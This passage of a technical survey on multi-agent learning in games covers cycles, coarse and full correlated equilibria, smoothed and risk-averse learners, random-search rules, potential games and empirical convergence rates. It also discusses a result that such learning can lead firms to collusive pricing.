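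Discounting lets the agents cut a long game short. With γ = 3/4, a target error of 0.1 requires 16 steps and a target of 0.01 requires 24. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the target error. This makes the total running time quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε but slower than an exponential.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove a lower bound, assuming that PPAD problems take exponential time. For any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always produce a suitable list of independent policies if the permitted error shrinks as a certain power of the game's size. Quasi-polynomial time is therefore about the best anyone can expect, although a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

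### Stable cycles from haggling

Cycles also appear as a goal in AI alignment research. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which a scholar on the MATS research programme wrote from a draft by Vanessa Kosoy, proposes a learning rule for repeated one-shot games. Each agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses about how the others behave. If a hypothesis leaves some of that behaviour open, the agent values the hypothesis by its worst case. The agent picks the hypothesis with the highest value and plays the best policy under it. When an observation contradicts the hypothesis, the agent discards it and picks again.

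In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents start by defecting, because the most attractive hypothesis is that the other will cooperate anyway. They soon find that this is false, so they move on to less ambitious hypotheses and lower their demands until their expectations are compatible. They can begin cooperating at the same moment because some hypotheses have the form "if I play this sequence of moves, the others will join me in that pattern". In a game where two friends prefer different pubs but would rather meet than drink alone, the agents end up splitting their time between the pubs.

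Each agent has finitely many hypotheses, so it must eventually stop discarding them. The agents then repeat a fixed sequence of actions, called a stable cycle in the proposal. The proposal's conjecture is that in two-player games this cycle is usually close to Pareto-optimal (no alternative would make one agent better off without hurting the other), except when one agent gets only what it could guarantee itself. Three or more agents can form coalitions that leave everyone worse off than necessary.

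The stability here differs from that of a cyclic equilibrium. An agent keeps to the cycle because nothing has contradicted its hypothesis, not because it has checked that every deviation would lower its payoff. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the payoff that hypothesis guarantees. It argues for its other claims informally, and the rule doesn't yet cover Markov games or hypotheses that involve chance. In a review of the post, Kosoy names the solution concept "haggling equilibrium" and says that the convergence claim is not yet even a rigorous conjecture.

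### Clocks, signals and bad advice

A cyclic equilibrium works only if the agents agree on which stage of the cycle they are in. Suppose that player 2's clock in the two-state game runs one stage behind, and that play starts in state 1 at player 1's first stage. Player 1 then sends just before player 2 sends play back, and each averages only 0.6 per step, less than in the stationary equilibrium. A step counter can easily keep the agents in agreement when they start together, as they do in a simulator, but not when they start at different times or can miss a step.

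A correlated policy has a similar problem with its signal. During no-regret learning in a one-shot game, the agents don't need a separate signal because the round number coordinates them. Each agent plays its round-500 policy when the others play theirs. After training ends, they need a shared random draw to pick a round and reproduce that match. A single developer running all the agents can easily give them the same seed, but competing organizations would have to agree on a source of randomness and a shared record of past policies.

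The most serious objection concerns the word "coarse". The definition lets an agent opt out only before it learns its part, so a coarse correlated equilibrium can include actions that no sensible agent would take. Consider this game:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 2, −1 |
| Player 1: C | −1, 2 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |

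A gives a higher payoff than C whatever the other player does. If a referee picks A, B or C at random and tells both players to choose it, each gets 7/3 on average by obeying. A player who opts out before hearing the letter gets 5/3 by always playing A or B, and less by always playing C. Following the referee is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both players choose C a third of the time and either would do better by switching to A when told to play C.

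A full correlated equilibrium rules this out, because no agent can gain by changing its action after learning its part. Garrido-Merchán points out that researchers often credit no-regret self-play with reaching correlated equilibria when it reaches only coarse ones. Agents can reach the stronger target by minimizing swap regret, which compares their play with what they would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another. Jin and colleagues' version of V-learning for this target needs A times as many episodes, where A is the number of actions, and it still needs the shared seed. The hardness results for coarse correlated equilibria also apply, because every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

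## The view that noise and exploration let real learners settle

In value iteration and iterated best response, an agent switches completely to whichever option looks better, however small the margin. Most learning programs instead change their policies in small steps, keep some randomness, try actions that look inferior, and may remember earlier rounds. On this view, the cycles in the earlier sections occur because the planners are exact, and practical learners can avoid them. Each of these differences restores convergence in some games, but always with a drawback.

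### Smoothed replies and small steps

A smoothed best response favours better actions but keeps some probability on all of them. The usual form is the softmax:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/T)

T is the temperature. As T approaches zero the reply becomes an ordinary best response, and at very high temperatures the agent ignores its payoffs and chooses uniformly.

Take matching pennies, with 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. If player 2 shows heads with probability y, heads is worth 2y − 1 to player 1 and tails is worth 1 − 2y. Player 1's smoothed reply is therefore to show heads with probability

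x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4y − 2)/T))

This reply has slope 1/T at the equilibrium, where y is ½. Player 2 wants to mismatch, so its reply has slope −1/T there. When both players reply at once, each round multiplies a small distance from equilibrium by 1/T. Play converges if T is above 1 and cycles if T is below 1. The table shows each player's chance of heads when both start at 60%.

| Round | T = 2 (player 1, player 2) | T = 0.5 (player 1, player 2) |
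|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |
| 1 | 55%, 45% | 69%, 31% |
| 2 | 48%, 48% | 18%, 18% |
| 3 | 49%, 51% | 7%, 93% |
| 4 | 51%, 51% | 97%, 97% |

At T = 0.5, play approaches a four-round cycle in which each player shows heads either 98% or 2% of the time. The threshold is the same if the players take turns.

Small steps do change it. Suppose each player moves only a fraction α of the way from its current mixture to its smoothed reply. Small disturbances then die out whenever

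α < 2T² / (1 + T²)

At T = 0.5, any α below 0.4 works, and at T = 0.1, any α below about 0.02 does. A small enough step works at every positive temperature, but no step size works for exact best responses. Convergence is slow at low temperatures: even with the best choice of α, the distance from equilibrium halves about every 6 rounds at T = 0.5, every 139 rounds at T = 0.1 and every 13,900 rounds at T = 0.01.

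Smoothing also helps in the two-state game where value iteration cycles. There, a change of 0.1 in one estimate could make player 2's value jump by 3.75. With softmax choices at temperature 1, the same change moves it by only about 0.07. Value iteration from zero then settles, but not at the equilibrium:

| Temperature | Player 1 sends | Player 2 sends | Largest gain from a best response | Largest stable step |
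|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | 67% | 42% | 0 | None |
| 0.1 | 64% | 40% | 0.07 | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 40% | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 49% | 43% | 0.49 | 1 (a full sweep) |

Full sweeps fail to settle below a temperature of about 0.55, but with small enough steps the values settle at any positive temperature. In the limit of very small steps, the choices depend on only two numbers, one value difference per player. If these numbers are plotted on a plane, the area of any patch of starting points keeps shrinking over time. A closed loop would enclose an area that stayed the same, so the values cannot cycle forever. A learner that takes small enough steps can therefore get close to the equilibrium of a game in which exact value iteration fails from every starting point.

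Noise doesn't always let learners settle. In Jordan's three-player game, where each player wants to differ from the next one around a ring, each player's smoothed reply has slope −1/(2T) at the equilibrium, where T is the temperature. Differences between the players then grow at a rate of 1/(4T) − 1, however small the steps, so play settles only if T is above ¼.

### How much exploration Q-learning needs

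Jordan's game is a single example. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, asked how much exploration agents need to settle in a typical game. Each agent in their network plays a two-agent game with every neighbour, using the same mixed strategy in every game and adding up the payoffs. It keeps a running average of each action's reward and chooses by softmax. If the agents settle, they reach a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a smoothed reply to the others' strategies.

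Hussain and Belardinelli drew the payoffs at random and varied the correlation between neighbours' payoffs from −1, which makes every game zero-sum, to 0, which makes the payoffs unrelated. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove had already proved convergence in exactly zero-sum networks at any positive temperature when steps are very small. As payoffs become less opposed, agents need more exploration to settle.

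The required temperature also rises with the number of neighbours per agent, but it doesn't depend on the total number of agents. In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, adding agents didn't change it. With 50 agents playing a variant of rock-paper-scissors, a temperature of about 0.3 was enough on a ring, while a fully connected network needed a much higher one. Part of this gap may arise because an agent with 49 neighbours adds up 49 payoffs, which makes the differences between its actions' total payoffs larger.

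The theory is exact only as the number of actions goes to infinity. Hussain and Belardinelli checked it on random games with 50 actions per agent, running each for 75,000 steps and examining the last 10,000. The predicted pattern held, although runs of this length are too short to tell very slow convergence from none. The games had no states, so the results do not directly cover Markov games.

### Adding risk aversion

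With smoothing alone, the temperature an agent needs depends on the payoffs, which it may not know. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, removed this dependence by also making the agents risk-averse. Each agent minimizes a cost:

costᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = max over p of [−Uᵢ(πᵢ, p) − Dᵢ(p, π₋ᵢ)] + εᵢ·νᵢ(πᵢ)

Uᵢ is the agent's expected payoff. The agent imagines an adversary who may replace the opponent's real strategy π₋ᵢ with a worse one, p, but incurs a penalty Dᵢ that grows with the difference. The last term, with strength εᵢ, acts as the temperature by penalizing strategies that are too close to deterministic.

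Under a standard penalty, a parameter τ sets how risk-averse an agent is. If an agent wins 1 or loses 1 depending on an opponent's coin flip, an agent with τ = 1 treats the flip as a sure loss of 0.43. An agent with τ = 10 treats it as a sure loss of 0.93, close to the worst case.

Risk aversion helps because, in the four-player game that includes the two imagined adversaries, each adversary loses whatever its real player gains from the payoff table. These payoffs cancel, so the two real players affect each other only through the penalties, which the designer chooses. If the noise is strong enough relative to the penalties, every coarse correlated equilibrium of the four-player game yields an equilibrium of the risk-averse game when each player uses its average strategy. No-regret learning finds coarse correlated equilibria, so it leads to independent strategies that need no shared signal.

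For the standard penalty and one common form of noise (the log-barrier), the condition is ε₁·ε₂ ≥ 1/(τ₁·τ₂). More risk-averse agents need less noise, and agents with no risk aversion would need an infinite amount. The condition does not depend on the payoffs.

The agents reach an equilibrium of a different game, in which they have different preferences. Even a zero-sum game can stop being strictly competitive after the change. Mazumdar and colleagues defend the new target with laboratory data. In 13 matrix games from earlier experiments, parameters that meet the condition reproduce people's average play to within 1%.

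Their result for Markov games covers games of known length. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, extended it to discounted games with two players. They show that a small change in the Q-values now causes only a small change in the equilibrium strategies, which rules out the sudden jumps that break Shapley's proof. The value update is a contraction again, provided that the discount factor satisfies

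γ ≤ m / (m + 2L·(√A₁ + √A₂))

Here A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions, m measures how strongly the noise and the penalties curve, and L limits how fast a penalty can grow as two strategies move apart.

This cap on the discount factor can't exceed 1/5 when each player has two actions, and more actions lower it further. Two different deterministic strategies are √2 apart, so the penalty between them is at most √2·L, and the required curvature makes it at least m. Therefore m can't exceed √2·L, which limits the cap. The two-state game's discount factor of 3/4 is well above 1/5. At 1/5, a reward three steps away gets less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one, so the theorem covers only agents that hardly look ahead. The proof also needs a penalty that obeys the triangle inequality, which the standard penalty above does not. The method may still work above the cap, but Zhang and Mazumdar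 ran no experiments that test this.

### Random search with a short memory

The 2003 impossibility theorem for uncoupled rules covers only rules that use neither randomness nor memory. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) worked out how much of each a rule needs to reach Nash equilibrium. The players in their model see everyone's actions but know only their own payoffs.

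Randomness alone isn't enough to make players settle. Suppose a player's next move can depend only on the current joint action. A player who is best-replying then has to stay put, because the others may be best-replying too, and moving would break an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell built a two-player game with three actions per player in which at least one player is best-replying at every joint action. Reaching the only pure equilibrium (one without randomization) would require both players to move at the same time, which can't happen because one of them always stays put.

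Remembering two periods instead of one solves the problem. Each player follows a simple rule:

- If everyone repeated their actions in the last two periods, and the player's own action is a best reply, play it again.
- Otherwise, choose an action uniformly at random.

All the players take the repetition as a signal to check their actions. If nobody objects, they keep those actions for good; otherwise, the search resumes. This rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one.

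Settling this way may take a very long time. If there are N joint actions and one of them is an equilibrium, the players have to hit it by chance twice in a row, which takes on the order of N² periods. For ten agents, this is about a million periods with two actions each and 10²⁰ with ten actions each. The search takes even longer if a whole policy is treated as one action. Two agents with ten states and two actions have about a million joint deterministic policies, so the search takes around 10¹² trials.

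Games like matching pennies have no pure equilibrium. For these, Hart and Mas-Colell have the players search for a repeating sequence of K joint actions whose frequencies form an approximate equilibrium. The players' long-run frequencies then converge, although the period-by-period probabilities may not. Their proof uses a K of 40 for matching pennies with an error of 0.2, and players would repeat a sequence of that length by chance about once in 10²⁴ attempts.

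In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues studied the moves that such searches allow. On a satisficing path, an agent that is already best-responding keeps its strategy, and any other agent may switch to any strategy, even one that isn't a best response. They proved that every finite one-shot game, with any number of players, has such a path from every starting point to a Nash equilibrium.

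In the proof, dissatisfied agents move in ways that make more agents dissatisfied. Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads. Player 1, who wants to match, is satisfied, and player 2's best response, tails, would restart the usual cycle. If player 2 instead shows heads 25% of the time, player 1 would rather show tails and player 2 would rather show tails every time. Now neither is satisfied, so both can move to the equilibrium in the same step. In larger games, the number of dissatisfied agents grows until either every agent can move or the remaining agents stay satisfied while the others complete an equilibrium.

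Yongacoglu and colleagues stress that this path is not a learning algorithm, because an analyst who already knows the equilibrium picks each move. The theorem shows that the rule "stay if satisfied" never makes an equilibrium unreachable, which removes an obstacle for algorithms that keep what works and experiment otherwise. It does not address how long random experiments would take to find such a path. For Markov games, earlier work had established such paths only for symmetric players.

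### Testing beliefs, and why the result can be collusion

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, combine smoothing, testing and random search in a rule for discounted general-sum Markov games. Each agent holds a belief about the other agents' stationary policies. Training runs in long epochs:

1. Every agent plays a smoothed best response to its belief and keeps this policy fixed for the whole epoch, while recording noisy signals of what the others do.
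2. At the end, each agent decides at random whether to test its belief. The test compares how well the belief explains the record with how well the best-fitting alternative does.
3. An agent whose belief fails draws a new one at random. An agent whose belief passes usually keeps it, but explores by drawing a new one anyway with probability ξ^f(V).
4. Each agent computes its smoothed best response to its current belief, and the next epoch begins.

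V is the discounted value the agent expects under its belief, f is a positive, increasing function, and ξ is a small number between 0 and 1. Agents that expect a higher value therefore explore less.

If every belief is close to the truth and every agent replies to its belief, the policies form an approximate stationary equilibrium. Wang and Wu prove that as ξ goes to zero, play spends almost all epochs at such points. Among them, it favours those that maximise the lowest f(V) across the agents.

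For example, suppose a game has two equilibria, one worth 4 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and another worth 2 to each. Let f(V) = V and ξ = 0.01. The second agent then explores after 1% of successful tests at the first equilibrium, while each agent explores after only 0.01% of them at the second. When one agent explores, its new policy can make the other's beliefs false, after which both search again and may end up anywhere. The unequal equilibrium breaks down roughly 50 times as often, so play spends most of its time at the equal one. The designer can also influence the outcome by giving one agent a lower f, which makes that agent explore more often and so favours equilibria that give it a higher value.

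This guarantee is stronger than convergence to a cyclic or correlated equilibrium, because the agents randomize independently and their policies are stationary. Convergence here means that the agents spend most of their time near equilibrium, since exploration eventually moves them away from every resting point.

Wang and Wu then apply the rule to Cournot competition, in which firms repeatedly choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The state is the public record of the last L periods, so firms can use policies that punish a rival for producing too much. With two firms, no costs and a price of 12 minus total output, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16 in the one-period equilibrium. If each made 3 units, both would earn 18, but either could cheat by making 4 and earn 20.

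With a memory of two periods, the firms can sustain the higher profit. They make 3 units each unless the record shows somebody cheated, in which case they make 4 each for two periods. Cheating gains 2 once and then loses 2 in each of the next two periods, so it doesn't pay if the discount factor is above about 0.62. Producing 4 units forever is still an equilibrium, but it gives the worse-off firm less, so firms that follow Wang and Wu's rule abandon it more often.

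Their theorem generalizes this result. If firms have a long enough memory, are patient enough and observe output accurately enough, the learning parameters can be set so that in every long-run outcome the worst-off firm earns more than the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium. Although no firm tries to maximize joint profit, identical firms can earn profits as close as desired to the highest that equal production allows, which in the example is the monopoly profit. Longer memory never lowers the minimum value that the firms expect under their beliefs.

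The theorem shows that a learning rule can settle reliably on an outcome that harms people outside the game, so convergence here is a problem for regulators. The result applies to firms that all use this rule, with a common f and suitable settings, and the same firms could settle on competition under a different rule. It doesn't show that pricing programs in actual markets will collude.

The rule is also demanding. The agents need a model of the game to compute their replies, and they have to coordinate their epochs and restarts. If the signals contain no noise, two firms with seven output levels have about 2,450 possible records when memory covers two periods and 288 million when it covers five. For an error of 0.1 in the two-state game, the proof's condition on the beliefs requires a grid with more than 100 million possible values for each probability.

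*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) describes agents that need less information. They do not know the game and see only the state and their own rewards. They try deterministic policies at random, and after each trial every agent broadcasts one bit. An agent may signal "content" only if no other policy would have increased its earnings by more than a set tolerance, and it is more likely to do so the more it earns. The agents then adopt the joint policy that most often left everyone content. This rule favours the equilibrium with the highest weighted total welfare, whereas Wang and Wu's favours the worst-off agent.

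The method can only find deterministic policies. No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium in the two-state game, so the agents could all be content with a joint policy only if player 2 tolerated missing a gain of 1.14. The number of joint policies to try also grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Learning at different speeds

Agents can also avoid cycles by changing how fast they learn instead of exploring at random. Bowling and Veloso introduced one such method, WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast" policy hill-climbing), in the early 2000s. Each agent shifts probability towards the action with the highest Q-value, in small steps when it is winning and in larger ones when it is losing. An agent counts as winning if its current policy earns more than its average past policy would.

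Matching pennies shows why this helps. When both players follow the slope of their payoffs in very small steps at the same constant speed, play circles the equilibrium forever at a fixed distance. Suppose instead that each player moves four times as fast when it is losing as when it is winning. In every quarter turn, one player is winning and the other is losing, and the difference in their speeds flattens the path. The distance from equilibrium halves each quarter turn, so it falls to a sixteenth of its starting value after a full turn. In general, each quarter turn multiplies the distance by the square root of the slow speed divided by the fast one.

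Bowling and Veloso's proof covers an idealized version of the rule, with infinitely small steps and exact knowledge of the slope, in repeated games with two players and two actions each. For WoLF-PHC, which learns from samples in games with many states, they had encouraging experiments but no such proof.

In two-timescale methods, each agent updates its strategy quickly and its value estimates slowly, as in Zhang's 2026 algorithm for zero-sum games. If the strategies settle in the current one-stage games before the values have moved much, the value updates behave like value iteration in small steps. According to Kiremitci and colleagues, Leslie and co-authors proved in 2020 that a method of this kind converges in two-agent zero-sum Markov games. Later work extended the approach to variants of fictitious play and Q-learning, mainly for zero-sum games and games in which all agents share one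 reward.

Value iteration already converges in these same two classes, for a similar reason. The fast part needs one-stage games in which simple learning settles, and the slow part needs an update that does not jump. A general-sum Markov game may fail either requirement. If one of its states contains Shapley's three-letter game, fictitious play keeps cycling there, and slowing down the value estimates does not stop it.

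### From tables to function approximation

All the guarantees in this section for learning in Markov games assume that the agent can keep a separate entry for every state, or can list the possible policies or beliefs. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside such tabular settings, even for a single learner. An agent with softmax replies in a table can adjust its reply in one state alone, but with a neural network, an update meant for one state also changes the agent's behaviour in others. Checking whether the network's policy is a best response also requires a separate training run.

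## The view that most games met in practice are well behaved, and the counts that test it

Instead of changing how agents learn, we can ask how often the difficult games come up. Theorists built the two-state game, Shapley's three-letter game and Jordan's ring to defeat particular procedures. People who train agents usually write the rewards themselves, and can give a team one shared reward or set two players directly against each other. Value iteration converges in both cases. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, draw a comparison with the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which performs badly on specially constructed problems but well on typical ones. If learning in games is similar, we can learn little about an ordinary training run from theorems about every possible game.

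### Why best responses stop in a potential game

In a potential game, one function Φ of the joint action rises whenever an agent improves its payoff by changing its own action. If the agents take turns switching to better actions, Φ rises with every switch, so play never returns to an earlier joint action. Since there are only finitely many joint actions, the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium.

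The intersection from the first section is a potential game. Suppose a driver gets 2 for rushing while the other yields, 1 for yielding while the other rushes, 0 if both yield and −10 in a crash. This function then works:

| Φ | Car 2 yields | Car 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 yields | 0 | 2 |
| Car 1 rushes | 2 | −9 |

If both drivers plan to rush and one switches to yielding, that driver gains 11 and Φ also rises by 11. If both plan to yield and one switches to rushing, that driver gains 2 and Φ rises by 2. The two highest values of Φ are at the two equilibria.

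The argument requires the agents to move one at a time. If both cars switch together, Φ alternates between −9 and 0 forever.

### Potential games with states

In a Markov game, Φ has to be a function of complete joint policies. Leonardos and colleagues studied such games, called Markov potential games, in 2021. As Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) set out in *NePPO*, the definition requires that whenever agent i alone changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′,

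Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where Jᵢ is agent i's expected discounted reward from a fixed or random starting state. The earlier argument carries over. An agent always has a deterministic best response, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so agents that best-respond in turn must stop. Leonardos and colleagues proved that policy-gradient methods, which shift action probabilities in small steps towards higher reward, converge in these games too.

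It is not enough for each state to be a potential game. In the two-state game where value iteration cycles, only one player has a choice in each state. That player's own payoff therefore serves as a potential for the state, whatever the future values are. But the whole game has no potential. Suppose play is equally likely to start in either state, and follow the best-response cycle:

| Policies before (player 1 / player 2) | Change | Gain to the player who changes |
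|---|---|---|
| Keep / keep | Player 1 sends | 8 to 10.5, a gain of 2.5 |
| Send / keep | Player 2 sends | 5 to 6, a gain of 1 |
| Send / send | Player 1 keeps | 0 to 3.5, a gain of 3.5 |
| Keep / send | Player 2 keeps | 0 to 2, a gain of 2 |

Φ would have to rise by 9 over the four changes, but the last change restores the original policies and so would return Φ to its starting value. Each state's potential reflects only the preferences of the player who chooses there. It doesn't include the choice's effect on the other player, whose payoff depends on what happens in both states.

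This problem disappears if actions do not affect which state comes next. If each state then has a potential that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of the agent that changes its action, the discounted sum of these potentials is a potential for the whole game. A reward shared by all agents is also sufficient, whatever the transitions, because the shared return can serve as Φ.

In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, Anand and Karmarkar (2026) train a central agent and many identical local agents on a shared reward. The central agent can observe only k of the local agents at each step. The two sides take turns learning a near-best response to each other's policy, starting with the central agent. Each update raises the shared return unless the possible gain is smaller than the learning error, so the process ends at an approximate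 equilibrium. The error is on the order of 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, so observing four times as many agents roughly halves it. The equilibrium may be only a local optimum, which the two sides could improve on by changing their policies together.

### Attempts in 2026 to widen the class

Kalanther and colleagues note that many real multi-agent problems are not zero-sum, cooperative, or potential games. One way to include more of them is to let the two sides of the definition above differ by up to α. If all the agents train on Φ as a shared reward and reach an equilibrium of that cooperative game, no agent can gain more than α in the original game by changing only its own policy.

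NePPO (near-potential policy optimization) checks the match only at the equilibrium of the cooperative game, for each agent's switch to its true best response. That switch cannot raise Φ, because the agents are at an equilibrium for Φ. If it raises the agent's own return, the mismatch is at least as large as that gain. A mismatch of at most α for every agent therefore guarantees an α-equilibrium. NePPO alternates between adjusting Φ to reduce the largest mismatch and training, both on Φ and for best responses.

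Kalanther and colleagues prove this guarantee for a Φ with a small mismatch, but they do not prove that the search finds such a Φ. The weaker condition also places almost no restriction on the game. In any game with an equilibrium, a Φ that peaks there has no mismatch, provided that agents with several best responses stay where they are. The hard part is then finding Φ. In one of their experiments, Φ is minus the squared distance from a movable point in strategy space, so searching for Φ means searching for the equilibrium itself.

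That experiment used six games, each with two players and two actions per player. NePPO left no player able to gain more than 0.052. Independent learners, each running the standard method PPO on its own reward, cycled in three games. In those three, best responses cycle through all four joint actions, as they do in matching pennies. The independent learners still came close to equilibrium in matching pennies, perhaps because a policy that starts out choosing both actions equally often is already at equilibrium. A third method, which trained the players on the sum of their rewards, left at least one player able to gain between 0.5 and 1.7 in the five games where that sum varied.

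Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, restrict the shape of each player's objective. Player i chooses a list of numbers xᵢ to minimize a cost fᵢ, which also depends on the others' numbers. Their n-sided PL condition, after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, requires some positive μᵢ for which

‖∇ᵢfᵢ(x)‖² ≥ 2μᵢ · [fᵢ(x) − min fᵢ(·, x₋ᵢ)]

at every x. The left side is the squared slope of the player's cost in its own numbers, and the bracket is what the player could gain from a best response. A player with much to gain always faces a steep slope, so a gradient method cannot stall at a point that is not an equilibrium. The condition holds in some linear-quadratic games, which are common in control engineering.

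But the players may never settle. Suppose player 1 picks a number x to minimize the cost (x − 2y)², and player 2 picks a number y to minimize (y − 2x)². Both costs meet the condition, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Each player's best response is twice the other's number, so starting from x = y = 1, best responses in turn give x = 2, y = 4, x = 8 and y = 16. Small gradient steps from the same point also diverge.

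Chao and Etesami prove that plain gradient steps shrink the players' total possible gain by a fixed factor per step, but only under a further inequality, which this example violates. Their adapted method does not need this inequality. When its other steps do not apply, it descends directly on the total possible gain, which in this example is (x − 2y)² + (y − 2x)² and has its only lowest point at the equilibrium. Because the method uses the slopes of every player's costs, it is not uncoupled, so Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem does not apply to it. Chao and Etesami assume that an equilibrium exists.

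A change in the order of moves might also help. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, study games in which a leader acts first at each state and a follower sees the action before replying. Without ties, each one-stage game then has exactly one solution. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, they prove that after k sweeps the leader's Q-values differ from their equilibrium values by at most

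6γᵏ/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ)

The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second does not. Here ε limits how much either player could lose if the other switched action. Setting ε to zero gives the saddle-point condition for Nash-Q.

No two Q-values can differ by more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ε is below 2/3. Jeong and Lee prove that some ε always works, but the value they give is 2/(1 − γ), which is at least 2. In the two-state game, only one player has a choice at a time, so the order of moves makes no difference. The leader-follower method is then ordinary value iteration and enters the same five-sweep loop. After dividing the rewards by 3 to fit the required range, ε is above 1.4, so the loop is consistent with the bound. Jeong and Lee tested their method on a game with one state, where the errors shrank geometrically.

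In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, Rasoul Etesami (2026) restricts the transitions instead. Each agent has a local state that depends only on its own actions, and agents affect each other only through the rewards. An agent's policy determines the share of time it spends in each pair of local state and action. In the long run, the probability of any combination of these pairs across agents is the product of the agents' shares. An agent's average reward is therefore linear in its own shares, and the Markov game becomes a one-shot game in which each agent chooses its shares.

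The agents in this method observe only their own states, actions and payoffs. Their regret per step against fixed policies falls roughly as 1/√T over T steps. The time required depends on the sizes of the local state spaces rather than the number of joint states, which is ten billion for ten agents with ten states each.

The agents' rewards can still conflict when their states are independent. Every one-shot game, including Shapley's and Jordan's, is a special case in which each agent has one local state. For arbitrary rewards, Etesami therefore guarantees only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The current policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if the game also satisfies variational stability, which roughly means that the agents' payoff gradients, taken together, always point towards the equilibrium. In matching pennies the gradients are perpendicular to that direction,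 so even this game fails the strict form of the condition. The results apply to long-run average rewards, not discounted ones.

### Counts with two agents and several states

None of these conditions shows how common convergence is. Zinkevich and colleagues estimated its frequency by running value iteration on random games. They drew each reward from the whole numbers 0 to 99, picked a random next state for each joint action, and set γ to 0.75. A run counted as converged if the last of 1,000 sweeps changed no value by more than 0.0001.

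Zinkevich and colleagues generated 1,000 turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. In every combination, value iteration failed to reach a stationary equilibrium in at most about 12% of the games. Of the games where it failed, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that value iteration did not find. When they also accepted cycles of up to 100 policies, value iteration converged in 99.99% of games.

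Convergence was less common when both agents chose at the same time. These tests used 100 random games and eight versions of value iteration, including the friend and foe versions. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions, none of the eight versions reached a stationary equilibrium. With a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere between about 18% and 35%. Value iteration that selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

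The share of games that converged fell as the number of states rose. Zinkevich and colleagues explain that value iteration has more chances to start cycling on some subset of the states in a larger game. If every state added the same independent risk, a 26% failure rate at ten states would mean a risk of about 3% per state, and only about 5% of games with 100 states would converge. The extrapolation is crude, but most training environments have far more than 100 states.

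Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, found a much higher failure rate in a single game with one state, which they took from Hart and Mas-Colell:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: C | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

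Both players choosing C is an equilibrium, and so is each player choosing A or B with equal probability. Prasad and colleagues ran three learning methods 100 times each, for 10,000 steps per run. In their own method, ON-SGSP, each agent tracks everyone's rewards and values while slowly adjusting its own policy.

| Outcome, number of runs | Nash-Q | Friend version of Q-learning | ON-SGSP |
|---|---|---|---|
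| Oscillated or settled off equilibrium | 95 | 40 | 0 |
| Settled on the A/B mixture | 2 | 0 | 99 |
| Settled on C | 3 | 60 | 1 |

Ties in the payoffs probably explain these failures, since the game has only one state and transitions therefore can't. When either player plays C, the other gets 1 whatever it does. Estimates from samples are rarely exactly equal, so the equilibrium at C can disappear from the estimated game after one update and return after another. Random payoffs almost never contain such ties, and Nash-Q did much better in Hu and Wellman's grid games. The figure of 95 therefore shows how badly Nash-Q can do rather than its usual performance. ON-SGSP converged every time, but in 99 runs it reached the equilibrium worth 0.5 per step to each player instead of the one worth 1.

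A second test shows that a potential game can still be slow to learn. In a game with 810,000 states, two agents on a 30-by-30 grid received the same reward, which increased as they got closer together. After about 50 million steps, which took nearly 50 hours, Nash-Q had brought the agents into an 8-by-8 area, but its policies were still changing. ON-SGSP brought them into a 4-by-4 area in about 20 million steps.

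### Counts with many agents and no states

Johnston and colleagues studied one-shot games with many players. They gave equal weight to every possible set of preferences without ties, which amounts to drawing each player's preferences at random.

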